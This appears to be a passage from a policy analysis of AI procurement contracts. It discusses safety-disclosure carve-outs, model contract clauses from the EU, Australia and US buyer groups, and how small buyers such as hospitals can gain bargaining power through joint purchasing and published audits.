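**Retaliation.** A developer might fear that a customer that hasn't paid its bills will report a trivial flaw to avoid cancellation. The words "because of" deal with this, since the developer can still cancel for another genuine reason. They also mean that the customer would have to prove why the developer cancelled. A stronger version would presume retaliation if the developer cancelled within, say, 90 days of a report, but few developers would accept that without something in return.

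The precedence provision prevents a confidentiality clause or new online terms from withdrawing the permission. A reseller will probably object that it cannot change the model developer's terms. As a fallback, it could promise to identify any supplier that refused to give the permission and explain which information the refusal affects. The hospital still couldn't share that information, but it would know this before it bought the tool.

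A hospital worried about lawsuits from patients may stay silent even when a carve-out allows it to speak, so it makes sense to pair the carve-out with an Australian-style duty on the seller to notify every customer.

### How widely buyers use the templates

The European Commission's procurement community published its first model clauses in September 2023. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* now offers a version for high-risk AI systems, a light version and a commentary. Wall, a lawyer, describes the clauses in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* as "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts, though this is an impression and not based on a count of contracts.

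In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 update minor and the commentary unhelpful about how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a serious weakness for safety disclosures, because the confidentiality clause will usually be in the main contract.

Australia published its first AI model clauses in March 2025, according to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a note from the government's lawyers. The full contract template came later and built on them. The clauses are not mandatory, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues expect other customers to adopt at least some of them (*New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, 2025). In the United States, members of the GovAI Coalition keep "complete authority" to adopt or reject its documents.

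No one appears to have counted how many signed contracts use any of the four templates. Such a count could mislead, because buyers can leave out the optional clauses. For example, a hospital could truthfully say it had used the EU's high-risk clauses after dropping the article that lets it share the developer's test reports.

### What small buyers can obtain

A small hospital may be able to negotiate a safety carve-out with a small app maker that needs customers. It is much less likely to get one from a large model developer, and the app maker cannot release the hospital from the model developer's restrictions.

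Large public buyers can set contract terms without a new AI law. The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, part of the state's standard purchasing terms, requires contractors to notify the state in writing if they supply generative AI they had not previously reported. FAS, a US science policy group, wants state governments to adopt standard AI clauses and to require sellers to complete a fact sheet before winning or renewing a contract. A small town buying through such a state contract could get terms it could not have negotiated alone.

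Joint purchasing offers similar bargaining power to buyers without the backing of a large state. Suppose 50 hospitals each spend 30 hours of a lawyer's time negotiating the same safety clause. That is 1,500 hours in total, and the developer risks only one small sale each time it refuses. If the hospitals negotiate as a group, even 200 hours of work comes to only four hours per hospital, and a refusal puts all 50 sales at risk.

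The GovAI Coalition has started to build this kind of cooperation. A committee planned to connect agencies that want to buy the same things, and it aimed for up to three joint purchasing agreements within 12 months. According to its slides, the coalition was also collecting members' AI contracts in a shared repository. A small agency negotiating with a seller could use the repository to show that the seller had already accepted a safety clause elsewhere. Private hospitals might struggle to contribute, because their confidentiality clauses may cover the contracts themselves.

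The Coalition's bargaining power is limited because any member can accept a seller's ordinary terms. A group that wanted a safety carve-out would have to agree not to buy without one, which is difficult if only one product meets an urgent need. Groups of private buyers should also take advice on competition law before they agree to refuse a seller.

Small buyers could also benefit from audits that larger buyers require. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments demand independent audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. If the auditor published a summary, a small clinic could read it without negotiating for access. But some developers do not sell to governments, and a summary might leave out the failure that matters to the clinic.

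Small buyers can probably get some of these terms without a law, mainly from smaller sellers or through a larger buyer's contract. A private clinic that deals directly with a major developer has neither advantage. A rule like the one under the Cures Act would help that clinic most, because it would limit the developer's terms for every customer.
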